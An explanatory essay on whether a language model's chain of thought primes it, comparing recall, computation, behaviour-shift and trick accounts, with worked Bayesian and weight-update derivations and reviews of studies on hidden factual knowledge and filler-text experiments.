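# Does a chain of thought prime a language model? Recall, changed behaviour, and how to tell either from a trick

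## What does it mean to say that a reasoning trace primes a model?

A chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, is the text that a large language model writes between receiving a question and giving its final answer. It may contain arithmetic, remembered facts, plans, false starts, or little more than a restatement of the question. If someone alters the trace and lets the model continue from the altered text, the final answer often changes too, and researchers disagree about why. One explanation, which borrows a term from psychology, is that the trace primes the model, meaning that its words make the model more likely to use knowledge or show behaviour it already has. Alternatively, the model may work out something new in the trace, or it may have settled on its answer before writing the trace. The change may also be a trick unrelated to what the trace means.

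### How a trace becomes input

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. For each token, the network runs a forward pass, in which it passes all the text so far through a fixed number of layers and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text. The next pass starts from this longer text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The explainer *Why does chain-of-thought prompting work?* summarises chain-of-thought prompting as letting the model write intermediate tokens before the answer and conditioning each new token on all the earlier ones.

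A sentence in the trace can therefore affect the answer in the same way as the question does, as input to the passes that produce the answer. The model need not have written that sentence; an experimenter can replace it, and the next pass will take in the replacement. The number of passes also matters, because each pass has a fixed depth, which limits how much step-by-step work the network can do before it has to produce a token. Every extra token brings another pass, and *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) discusses this as a possible way around the depth limit.

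In symbols, let *q* be the question, *t* the trace and *a* the answer. The probability of an answer is then

P(a | q) = Σ P(t | q) × P(a | q, t)

where the sum runs over every trace the model might write. P(t | q) is how likely the question is to lead to a given trace, and P(a | q, t) is how likely that trace is to lead to the answer. An edit leaves *q* alone and puts a different trace, *t′*, in place of *t*. If P(a | q, t′) differs from P(a | q, t), the edit made a difference to the answer, but the inequality does not tell us what kind of difference it was.

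Reasoning models are language models whose training leads them to write a long trace before they answer. *Rotate2Think* (2026) attributes them to two developments: prompts that elicit a chain of thought, and large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Some reasoning models are hybrids whose trace a user can switch on or off. Gekhman and colleagues used hybrids because the weights are the same in both modes, so a difference between the answers cannot come from a difference in parametric knowledge, meaning the facts stored in the weights.

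Suppose a walker asks a model whether she can finish a 16-kilometre hill walk in the Scottish Highlands before sunset if she sets off at one o'clock on 5 November. In its reasoning trace, the model restates her plan and then writes, "The path is well marked and easy to follow." It answers yes. An experimenter replaces that sentence with "The days are short in the Highlands in November" and lets the model continue from there. It now answers no and tells her to start in the morning. The question and the model's weights are the same in both runs, and both sentences are nine words long.

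### Priming in psychology

Psychologists use "priming" for two rather different claims, and the evidence for them is of very different quality.

In semantic priming, encountering one concept makes related concepts easier to access. In an example from *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024), a person who has just seen the word *nurse* will generally recognise *doctor* faster than a person who has just seen *cat*. The classic explanation is spreading activation, which Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus developed in a 1975 paper. They pictured memory as a network of linked concepts, with closely related concepts close together. Thinking of one concept sends activation along the links to its neighbours and briefly lowers the threshold for retrieving them. Other theories explain the effect without links, saying that *dog* helps people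 recognise *cat* because the two representations share features such as fur. The effect itself is well established. *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (2025) analysed data from 25,163 participants in 19 languages and found that people responded faster to related word pairs than to unrelated ones.

Behavioural priming, also known as social priming, is the bolder claim that a prime can change what people do, often without their noticing. In the best-known experiment, published by John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows in 1996, students unscrambled sentences containing words about old age and then walked more slowly down a corridor. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) reports very large effects of 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations, from two studies of only 30 students each.

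Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the study with 120 students, using hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. Primed students took 6.27 seconds to cover the distance and the others took 6.39, which was not a significant difference. A second experiment, with 50 students, varied what the experimenters believed. When experimenters expected primed students to walk slowly, the primed students were slower (6.95 seconds against 6.52). When experimenters expected the opposite, the sensors showed no effect of the words. Doyen and colleagues concluded that both the prime and the experimenter's expectations played a part. An effect that seems to come from a word's meaning can therefore depend on something else, such as what the experimenter expects.

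The wider literature on behavioural priming is still in dispute. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, pooled 351 studies and found a moderate effect of 0.37 standard deviations, which persisted after several corrections for publication bias. Mac Giolla and colleagues looked only at close replications, 70 of them. Of the 18 whose team included an author of the original study, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 by independent teams did, and their average effect was 0.002. Replication Index adds that the preregistered studies in Dai and colleagues' data average 0.02. The independent replications deserve more weight, because a pooled average inherits the bias of its studies and no statistical correction reliably removes it. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a 2022 lecture, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called behavioural priming research "effectively dead" and described how he had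 retracted a chapter of his own that relied on such findings.

### What carries over to a language model

Gekhman and colleagues, citing Collins and Loftus, apply the semantic sense of priming to reasoning models. They propose that writing down related facts helps a model recall the answer. They call this factual priming and report that it has a measurable effect. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026), a plain-language account of the same work, gives the example of a model that cannot name the tenth king of Nepal outright but can after listing the previous nine.

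From the analogy, it is reasonable to expect that text related to the answer should help more than unrelated text of the same length, and that text about a related but wrong concept might mislead the model. We can infer little from it about mechanism. The human evidence consists largely of response times, but a forward pass runs through the same layers whichever token comes out, so a prime can change a token's probability but not how quickly the model finds it. Activation in human memory also fades, while the sentence about short November days stays in the context word for word, available to every later pass. The analogy also doesn't imply unconscious influence.

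The failed replications of behavioural priming are weak evidence for or against priming in language models. A model could change its behaviour in response to a sentence even if the students in those studies did not. The second experiment of Doyen and colleagues is still a useful warning, because whoever writes a replacement sentence for a trace expects a particular result and can easily write one that gives away the wanted answer.

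The word "priming" can refer to different mechanisms. Replication Index makes this point about sports physiology, where it means a bout of exercise before a competition. AI research also uses the word in different ways. In *From Storage to Access* (2026), Priming is a stage of training that alters the weights. In *Rotate2Think*, it is a geometric adjustment to the model's internal state at the start of a trace. The walker's question concerns a narrower sense, in which earlier text makes certain stored content or behaviour more likely to appear later without changing the weights.

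### Five explanations of one changed answer

On the **recall account**, a trace changes the answer by making stored knowledge easier to reach. The model's weights store the fact that the sun sets in the Highlands at around half past four in early November. A sentence about short days helped the model recall that fact and answer no, whereas a sentence about a well-marked path did not. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes the right reasoning for recall as whatever elicits the memory, so it need not be deductive or even make sense to a human reader.

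According to the **computation account**, a reasoning trace affects the answer mainly by producing intermediate results that the model had not stored. Walking sixteen kilometres at four kilometres an hour takes four hours, so the walker who sets out at one o'clock finishes at five, after sunset. The model probably had not seen this walker's finishing time in its training data, so it had to calculate it. The new sentence mattered because it led the model to consider the time. The model still had to recall when the sun sets. A single answer can therefore depend on both recall and computation, in which case the disagreement is about how much each contributes.

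On the **behaviour account**, the sentence changes how the model tends to behave for the rest of the context. Much of what people write about short winter days in the hills is presumably warning and advice, so a model that continues such text may start to write like a careful adviser. It could then say no without ever arriving at a sunset time. Wang, Ma and Xu treat step-by-step reasoning similarly, as a potential that base models (those without specialised training) already have and that changing their hidden states can bring out.

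The model may instead have settled on its answer when it read the question, before it wrote the trace. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues that traces often diverge from the real decision process, because models use shortcuts or knowledge that they leave unstated. In the walker's case the edit did change the answer, which seems to count against this view, but a defender could reply in two ways. The model may have been almost as likely to answer no as yes, so that almost any change would have switched its answer. Or the yes was firm, and the model abandoned it only because somebody else's sentence appeared in the middle of its text. The second reply has some force, because an edit that changes the answer shows that a trace *can* matter, but not that the original sentence about the path affected the answer in the unedited run.

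A **trick** is a change in output that does not depend on what the trace means, or that comes from copying text from the trace or following an instruction inserted in it. If nine random words in the same place turned the answer to "no" just as often, the shortness of the days did not cause the change. If the replacement had been "So she will not be back in time", the model could have copied the answer from it.

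Calling an effect a "trick" in this sense means only that it isn't priming, and the effect may still be useful. Meaningless text can give a model extra forward passes, and Gekhman and colleagues present evidence that the model uses them. That processing is real, but it doesn't depend on the meaning of the trace. Extra passes are unlikely to explain the walker's case, because the two sentences are about equally long.

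### From a changed answer to changed behaviour

Recall and changed behaviour are listed separately above, but they can be two steps of one process. The recall account is about the source of the change, which is something already stored in the model, and the behaviour account is about its effect. For example, the sentence about November may bring up stored material about dusk, cold and lost walkers, and with that material active the model may give more careful advice. Recall can also happen without a broader change in behaviour. If the sentence brings up only a sunset time, one answer changes and the model is otherwise unchanged.

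Together, the two steps make a general hypothesis that a trace draws on structure the model already has and, in doing so, shifts how the model behaves for the rest of the context. This hypothesis does not appear to have a single author. Gekhman and colleagues coined "factual priming" for the recall of facts, which is only part of the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues use different terms to write about eliciting a way of reasoning.

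The hypothesis needs a definition of behaviour that covers more than one answer. A model's output is sampled from a distribution, so it may be yes on one run and no on the next by chance. If the walker gets a yes in 90 runs out of 100 with the old sentence and in 15 out of 100 with the new one, chance is not a plausible explanation, but the change still concerns a single question. A model's *effective behaviour* under a trace *t* is the collection of its output distributions P(y | t, x), with *t* in the context, for further inputs *x* from some broad set *D*. The shift between *t* and *t′* is the average distance between P(y | t, x) and P(y | t′, x) across *D*.

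A real shift should therefore show on inputs the trace does not mention. With the November sentence still in the context, someone might ask the model whether to eat rice that has stood out overnight, or whether to lend a friend most of their savings. If the sentence only brought up a sunset time, the answers should stay the same, because a sunset time is irrelevant to both questions. If it made the model more cautious, the model should advise more strongly against both. It should also be more likely to say yes when asked whether to have the brakes checked before a long drive, which would distinguish caution from a tendency to say "no".

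Shifts vary in how far they spread. A model might become careful only about daylight and weather. That would still be a change in behaviour if it appeared on questions whose answers the trace does not supply, but an experimenter whose *D* contained only questions about food and money would miss it.

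## How can a trace change behaviour when the weights stay fixed?

If a sentence about short November days makes a model more careful for the rest of a conversation, it has changed the model's input but not its weights. A fixed network can respond differently to different inputs, but that doesn't explain why one sentence would affect advice on subjects it doesn't mention. The best-developed explanation is that the sentence serves as evidence about what kind of text the model is continuing. More recent work shows that the sentence has the same effect as a small, temporary change to the weights, but this explains much less.

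### Text as evidence

Most documents are consistent from one sentence to the next. An anxious letter, for example, usually stays anxious. A model therefore predicts the next token better if it can infer what kind of document the text comes from. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to explain in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. In the paper's illustration, a prompt gives the nationalities of Albert Einstein and Mahatma Gandhi and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On this theory, the examples make it likely that the text is of a kind in which nationalities follow names. The model's ability to continue such text, including its information about Curie, comes from training.

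Let *x* be the current question, *t* the text before it, *y* the output and *c* a hidden variable that the model has to infer. Then

P(y | x, t) = Σ P(y | x, t, c) × P(c | x, t)

where the sum runs over the possible values of *c*. Xie and colleagues call *c* a concept, but it could equally be a topic, a genre or a disposition such as caution. By Bayes' rule, P(c | x, t) is proportional to P(c | x) × P(t | x, c), which is how probable *c* was before the text multiplied by how probable the text is if *c* is true.

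Suppose a model can answer the walker as a bold adviser or as a cautious one. Before it writes any trace, the probability is 0.2 for bold and 0.8 for cautious. A bold adviser has a 0.6 chance of writing that a little darkness never hurt anyone, and a cautious adviser has a 0.1 chance. Once that sentence is in the trace, the probability of the bold disposition is

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

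Suppose the bold adviser tells the walker to go 90% of the time and the cautious one does so 10% of the time. Before the sentence, the walker's chance of being told to go is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 26%. Afterwards it is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%.

The remark about darkness contains no fact about the route or the sunset, yet it more than doubles the chance of risky advice. If the same disposition governs advice about money, the model also becomes more likely to recommend lending a friend most of one's savings. A second sentence of the same kind would raise the probability of boldness to 0.9 and the chance of risky advice to 82%, if the two sentences are independent given the disposition. Further sentences like these can't raise the chance of risky advice above 90%, because they only shift probability between dispositions the model already has.

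The hidden variable could also be a topic. A sentence about November in the Highlands makes it more likely that the text is about winter hillwalking, and such text is more likely to include facts about sunset times. The Bayesian account therefore fits both recall and changed behaviour, and is not evidence for one over the other.

Xie and colleagues' proof assumes that each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, a simple random process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each one, and that the language model has learned the training distribution perfectly. Under those assumptions, the model settles on the right concept as examples accumulate, provided that the examples carry enough information about the concept to outweigh the odd format of the prompt. The format is odd because a real biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". They then trained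 small networks on artificial documents of this kind. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and the effect depended on the hidden concepts in the training data.

Real language models don't fit these assumptions exactly, and the theory is about examples in a prompt, so applying it to reasoning traces is an extrapolation. The point about odd formats still matters for experiments, because an inserted sentence may be one the model would rarely write at that point, and may then count as evidence for a different kind of document.

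### Do self-written traces shift the average answer?

On the Bayesian account, traces that the model writes itself should change its behaviour in individual runs but not on average. In the example, the model writes the sentence about darkness in 20% of runs, and the chance of risky advice in those runs is 58%. In the other 80%, the sentence's absence is mild evidence of caution, so the probability of boldness falls to 0.1 and the chance of risky advice to 18%. The average over all runs is 0.2 × 58% + 0.8 × 18% = 26%, the same as the rate without a trace.

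If a model's direct answers and its answers after a trace come from one joint distribution over traces and answers, the probability of answering a directly to question q must equal Σₜ P(t | q) × P(a | q, t), the probability of a after a trace t, averaged over the model's own traces. For an ideal reasoner, the two are equal by the law of total probability. A language model's design doesn't guarantee this, because the network computes the two probabilities separately.

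A systematic shift in the average therefore shows that direct answers and answers given after a trace do not come from one joint distribution. Suppose a model gets 40% of questions right when it answers directly and 70% right after its own traces. Inference about a hidden disposition cannot account for the extra 30 percentage points, because an ideal Bayesian learns nothing about the world from text that it generated itself. If a model primes itself and does better on average, it must have been using the information in its weights poorly when it answered directly.

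An experimenter has to rule out some uninteresting causes of an average shift before drawing conclusions about the reasoning. Software that always picks the most probable continuation would never produce the sentence about darkness, so the chance of risky advice would be 18%. An instruction to think step by step is extra text that may change the answer before the model has written any reasoning. Developers may also have trained the model much more heavily on answers that follow a trace.

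This constraint doesn't apply to inserted traces. If someone inserts the sentence about darkness into every run, a perfectly coherent model will give risky advice 58% of the time, even though it averages 26% when it writes its own traces. A shift after an insertion is therefore compatible with the Bayesian account, while an average shift after self-written traces is not. The sentence also affects the average more in the experiment than in ordinary use, where it would appear in only a fifth of runs.

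A closely related condition, the martingale property, requires that the expected value of a future belief equal the present belief. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested this property on exchangeable data, whose order carries no information, such as the results of coin flips. When models extended such sequences with their own samples, they generally satisfied the property over short stretches but departed from it significantly over longer ones.

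*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for chains of thought. In the study, six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, reasoned about forecasting questions, contested opinions from an online forum and whether a conference should accept a paper. A separate judge model rated the belief expressed at each step on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line relating the change in belief to the starting belief. For a Bayesian reasoner the slope should be zero, but it was positive in 51 of the 54 chain-of-thought set-ups, so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. On the forum opinions the slope averaged 0.103 per step. At that rate, a belief that starts at 0.8 gains about 0.06 more in one step than a belief that starts at 0.2.

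Random errors by the judge are unlikely to explain this, because they would push the slope below zero. A writing convention might explain it. People often open an argument tentatively and end it firmly, and a model that imitates them would sound more certain with each step even if its underlying probabilities had not moved. It would be better to read those probabilities directly, as *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) does by using questions with a discrete set of answers and tracking the model's predictions as it conditions on answers it has already given. The result from He and colleagues is good evidence that the confidence expressed in a trace drifts predictably, but weaker evidence about what the model would have answered without a trace.

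### Chaining facts that rarely appear together

A direct answer can fall short of what a model's own knowledge implies. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, give the example of a model trained on Wikipedia that has to describe the climate of France's capital. Articles about countries name the capital and articles about cities describe the climate, but an article about a country rarely gives the climate of its capital. The model has therefore had little opportunity to learn the connection directly. It can still get there through the city:

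P(climate | country) = Σ P(climate | capital) × P(capital | country)

The sum runs over possible capitals. The formula is valid if the country adds no information about the climate once we know the capital. By writing "the capital of France is Paris" first, the model replaces one poorly learned association with two well-learned ones.

Prystawski and colleagues proved a version of this for a chain of variables and a learner trained only on neighbouring pairs. They gave the learner a slight bias towards treating all values as equally likely. For two variables that never appear together, its direct estimate depends only on that bias, so it is uniform. If the learner works through the variables in between, its estimate is a blend of the true probability and the uniform one, and this is always closer to the truth than the direct estimate. For example, if there are two possible values, the true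 probability is 0.9 and the blend puts 60% of its weight on the truth, the direct estimate is 0.5 and the step-by-step estimate is 0.74.

They then trained small transformers from scratch on data from ten artificial networks, each with 100 interrelated yes-or-no variables. A training sample usually showed only a cluster of closely connected variables, and the researchers kept 25 strongly related pairs from ever appearing together. The models predicted these pairs much more accurately if they first generated relevant variables. Generating the same number of irrelevant variables did not help, so extra text alone was not enough. Intermediate steps also didn't help much when the training samples showed almost all the variables at once. When a pair had appeared together in training, the models trained on local clusters predicted it almost perfectly without any steps.

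These experiments show how the consistency condition can fail. Without intermediate steps, the models tended to fall back on how common each value was overall, whereas their average over sampled traces came close to the correct conditional probability. All the necessary information was in the weights, but the direct route did not combine it. (Some problems also provably need more serial steps than one forward pass contains.)

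The result suggests that the model recalls each link in the chain but computes the connection between the two ends. The links are learned associations, which the trace helps the model use. The connection was new to the model because the researchers had kept it out of the training data. It is unclear how often traces work this way in a large model, because its training text contains many more direct connections than these artificial samples did.

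*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses a purer case of computation. A model receives numerical examples and writes successive estimates of the rule behind them, adding each estimate to its context. Every step multiplies the remaining error by the same matrix. In one dimension, a multiplier of 0.5 would reduce the error to an eighth of its size in three steps, while a multiplier of −1.2 would make it larger at every step. Longer reasoning helps most when the model has trained on varied tasks and has plenty of examples in context, but it can amplify errors if the training tasks were not varied enough. The weights never change, and the output improves only because the written estimate does. No disposition is involved, so a change in output under fixed weights is not by itself a sign of priming. But the "thoughts" in this theory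 are lists of numbers, so it is better evidence of what is possible than of what happens when a language model reasons in sentences.

### Context as a temporary change to the weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings information from earlier tokens to the current position, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that the effect of earlier text on such a block is mathematically equivalent to a change in the feed-forward weights.

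The derivation is short. Let *x* now stand for the current token, A(x) for the vector that attention produces when no trace comes before it, and A(t, x) for the vector it produces when trace *t* does. The difference, ΔA = A(t, x) − A(x), is what the trace contributes at this point. The feed-forward network begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix W, so with the trace present it computes

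W A(t, x) = W A(x) + W ΔA

To get the same result without the trace, we need a matrix M such that (W + M) A(x) = W A(t, x). This simplifies to M A(x) = W ΔA, and one solution is

M = (W ΔA) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying M by A(x) produces the factor A(x)ᵀ A(x), which equals ‖A(x)‖², so it cancels the denominator and leaves W ΔA. The rest of the network therefore receives the same numbers in both cases and gives the same output. M is a column vector multiplied by a row vector, so it has rank one, the simplest kind of change to a matrix. Dherin and colleagues prove that M has the smallest sum of squared entries of any matrix that satisfies the equation.

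For a two-dimensional example, let W have rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and let A(x) = (1, 2). Without the trace, W A(x) = (2, 3). Suppose the trace changes the attention output to (3, 1), which gives W A(t, x) = (6, 4). Then ΔA = (2, −1), W ΔA = (4, 1) and ‖A(x)‖² = 5. The formula gives a matrix M with rows (0.8, 1.6) and (0.2, 0.4). Adding M to W produces rows (2.8, 1.6) and (1.2, 1.4), and multiplying that matrix by the original vector (1, 2) gives (6, 4), which equals W A(t, x).

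The formula holds only when A(x) is non-zero, and in this form it applies to one simplified block. Real blocks also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and so give the trace a second way to affect the output. Dherin and colleagues account for these by adding a change to a bias vector, and they extend the result to a stack of blocks. They checked it on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the outputs of the original and patched networks agreed to about a millionth.

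*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extended the result to any token position, to blocks beyond the first and to a more realistic arrangement of skip connections and normalisation. Innocenti and Achour confirmed it on a five-layer regression model, for one step of generation at a time. This version needs bias terms, which many modern language models lack. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) presented patches that work without bias terms and tested them on two open models, Google's Gemma 3 and Falcon. In one test, Gemma 3 had to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. With high-precision arithmetic, the patched model chose the same tokens without the prompt as the original did with it, but the researchers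 had to compute a new patch for every token.

### Why the identity cannot settle the question

The derivation does not depend on what the trace means. Nine random words in the walker's trace would also change the attention output, and the same formula would turn that change into a matrix M. Dherin and colleagues point out that the result holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of an untrained network. Such a network has no facts to recall and no disposition to bring out. The identity therefore holds whether the trace works by recall, computation, a shift in behaviour or a trick.

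Dherin and colleagues see a possible link between context and stored knowledge, because engineers can edit a fact in a language model by making a rank-one change to its weights. Context may act on the same machinery. The resemblance is suggestive, but the shared rank is weak evidence, because a rank-one matrix can offset any change in one input vector, whether or not a fact is involved.

The patch also depends on the current token. In the two-dimensional example, suppose another token's attention output without the trace is (2, −1). Multiplying M by this vector gives (0, 0), so the patch has no effect on that token. The trace would normally affect it too, but reproducing that effect would take a different patch. The behaviour account requires a shift that holds across many questions, but the identity guarantees only a separate adjustment for each token.

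A single patch that worked for many inputs would be more informative. Dherin and colleagues looked for one by fitting a fixed matrix to the separate patches for up to 100 inputs. As the set grew, the patch worked nearly as well on new inputs as on those used to fit it. If one such patch reproduced the effect of the November sentence on questions about leftover rice and lending money, that would be good evidence of a general shift. Their experiment is far from showing this, because it used a single-layer transformer trained on linear regression.

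The patch changes with each new token, and Dherin and colleagues show that these changes can be written as steps of gradient descent, the method used to train networks. This is weak evidence that the model learns from its trace because, as they acknowledge, simple algebra allows any series of additions to a matrix to be written that way. Their comparison with real training is stronger evidence. In a regression task, the implicit changes pointed in much the same direction as the changes produced by training the weights on the same examples. But those examples came with correct answers, which a reasoning trace usually doesn't have.

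The patch also doesn't show where in the network the trace has its effect. The model never computes M, and Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many different patches would give the same output. In principle, the final layer alone could absorb the effect of the whole context. They also caution that the equivalence does not show that a transformer runs such a learning procedure. To find out what a particular trace does, researchers have to measure how the activations change and compare the changes across traces and questions.

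The trace's effect lasts only as long as its text remains in the context. If the walker opens a new conversation without the sentence about darkness, ΔA is gone and the network runs on its original W. In the Bayesian example, the probability of boldness returns to 0.2 and the chance of risky advice to 26%.

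## Does a trace help a model recall what it already knows?

To support the recall account, researchers have to show that a model's weights contain facts it fails to produce when it answers directly, and that the content of a trace helps the model produce them. They have good evidence that models store facts they rarely or never express. The evidence that a trace's content helps is weaker, because meaningless text gives most of the improvement when a model answers only once.

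### Facts that are stored but hard to reach

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested whether models encode more facts than they express. They put about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers and added the correct one if the model had not produced it. They then scored every answer in two ways. External scores used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the answer. The internal score came from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They had trained it on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. They defined a model's knowledge of a fact, relative to a scoring method, as

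K = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs)

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine also called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" only 0.012. The researchers show six candidate answers, two right and four wrong, which make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The generation probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, so K was 0.375. The probe did so in all eight, so K was 1. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in 1,000 samples.

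On average, the probe's K was 40% higher than that of the best external score. The gap was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. On 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though none of the 1,000 samples was correct. This is good evidence that the models have knowledge they don't express, but it concerns recognition, because the researchers had to supply the answer before the probe could rank it. A probe might also rank "Volvo Buses" highly because the model associates Volvo with buses, even if the model has stored nothing about the B58.

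Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, relied only on models' outputs, so they could include commercial models. They tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They say a model encodes a fact if, without reasoning, it can supply the fact after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article. This test has two versions, and a model needs to pass only one. They say a model knows the fact if it can answer four separate questions without that passage. Two questions run in the original direction (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two run in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). To pass a test, the model has to get more than half of its gradable responses right.

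GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without reasoning and 11–12% with it.

The definitions create part of this gap, because a model has to pass only one of two tests to count as encoding a fact but all four to count as knowing it. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would count as encoding 99% of facts but knowing only 66%, even though all the tests were equally hard. Real results for the same fact are correlated, so the distortion is smaller, but it still makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

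Comparisons that apply the same test to different facts are safer. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from popular pages and 94.5% of facts from obscure ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. Nearly all the models found reversed questions harder when they had to produce the answer, but no harder when they could choose it from a list. These patterns suggest that a model can fail to recall a fact it has stored.

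When models trained to reason did so, they came to know 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that reasoning mainly helps recall. They acknowledge that inference from other facts could produce some of the same pattern, since a model that lacks a fact may also lack the facts needed to infer it. Reasoning added 20.1 points for obscure facts and 11.3 for popular ones, so they also say that it helps most where direct recall is weakest. But the models had missed more of the obscure facts to begin with, and reasoning recovered a smaller share of those, about 55% compared with 73% of the popular facts they had missed.

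### Switching reasoning on

Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of traces more directly in *Thinking to Recall*, the 2026 study that introduced factual priming. They used three hybrid models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, with reasoning switched on or off. The models answered 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which fills fixed templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" The models had no access to search. For each question the researchers sampled up to 100 answers and estimated pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If c of n answers are correct, the estimate is

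pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A question with two correct answers in 100 has a pass@1 of 2%, a pass@10 of 19% and a pass@50 of 75%. At large k, the measure shows whether a model can reach an answer at all, even if it usually says something else.

Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both datasets, and the advantage often grew with k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled the score at some values of k. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning lets models produce answers that are "effectively unreachable" without it. "Rare" would be safer, because an answer with a 0.5% chance on each attempt has about a 61% chance of never appearing in 100 samples.

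A high pass@k can also come from guessing. If a question asks for a year and the trace leads the model to try a wider range of years, pass@100 rises without any better recall. Guessing can't be the whole explanation, though, because reasoning raised the accuracy of single answers too. Calderon and colleagues also found that reasoning made models more consistently correct on the same question, while more varied guessing should have made them less consistent.

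A model might also do better because it declines fewer questions. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, told most of their models to answer only if they were sure. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer about SimpleQA questions, 95% of its new errors were on questions it had previously declined. Longer reasoning had made the model answer more often, which is a change in behaviour. Pass@k counts both refusals and wrong answers as failures, so it cannot distinguish better recall from more guessing.

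Gekhman and colleagues also checked whether reasoning helped by breaking complex questions into steps. They summarised the gain in a single number,

Ω = Σ k × g(k) / Σ k

where g(k) is the relative improvement in pass@k and both sums run from k = 1 to 100. The gain at k = 100 therefore counts a hundred times as much as the gain at k = 1. Questions that the dataset's labels mark as multi-step or as requiring reasoning did not gain detectably more than simple ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 95% confidence interval for the complex questions even included zero.

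There were few complex questions, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. A better argument against decomposition is that 903 of the 1,000 SimpleQA-Verified questions, and all the EntityQuestions templates, ask for a single fact. Breaking questions into parts can therefore hardly explain most of the improvement.

### How much does meaningless text recover?

For the experiments on mechanism, Gekhman and colleagues used only Gemini 2.5 Flash. They replaced each trace with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original, and had the model answer from there. If the benefit of reasoning came entirely from the facts in the trace, this filler should not have helped. (Earlier studies of filler in older models had found no benefit.) But it raised single-answer accuracy by 5.6 points on one dataset and 9.7 on the other:

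| Single-answer accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Flash | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Filler as long as the original trace | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary reasoning | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The bottom row comes from a separate analysis that left out questions lacking certain kinds of trace. It covers 975 of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA-Verified and 961 of the 1,000 in EntityQuestions, so its samples differ slightly from those in the other rows. The omitted questions could shift the scores by only a few points. If the model got them all wrong, ordinary reasoning would score 27.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and 54.7% on EntityQuestions. If it got them all right, the scores would be 29.7% and 58.6%. Filler therefore recovers between 62% and 85% of the gain from reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified, and at least 75% on EntityQuestions.

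When a model answers only once, replacing the filler with a real trace adds at most about 3.5 points. The evidence for factual priming comes more from results at large k, where no length of filler that the researchers tried fully matched ordinary reasoning. Even so, we can't credit most of the single-answer gain to extra processing and only the remainder to facts, because either could be enough to produce the same answers. A model might recall an author after a thousand tokens of filler or after a short list of the author's other books.

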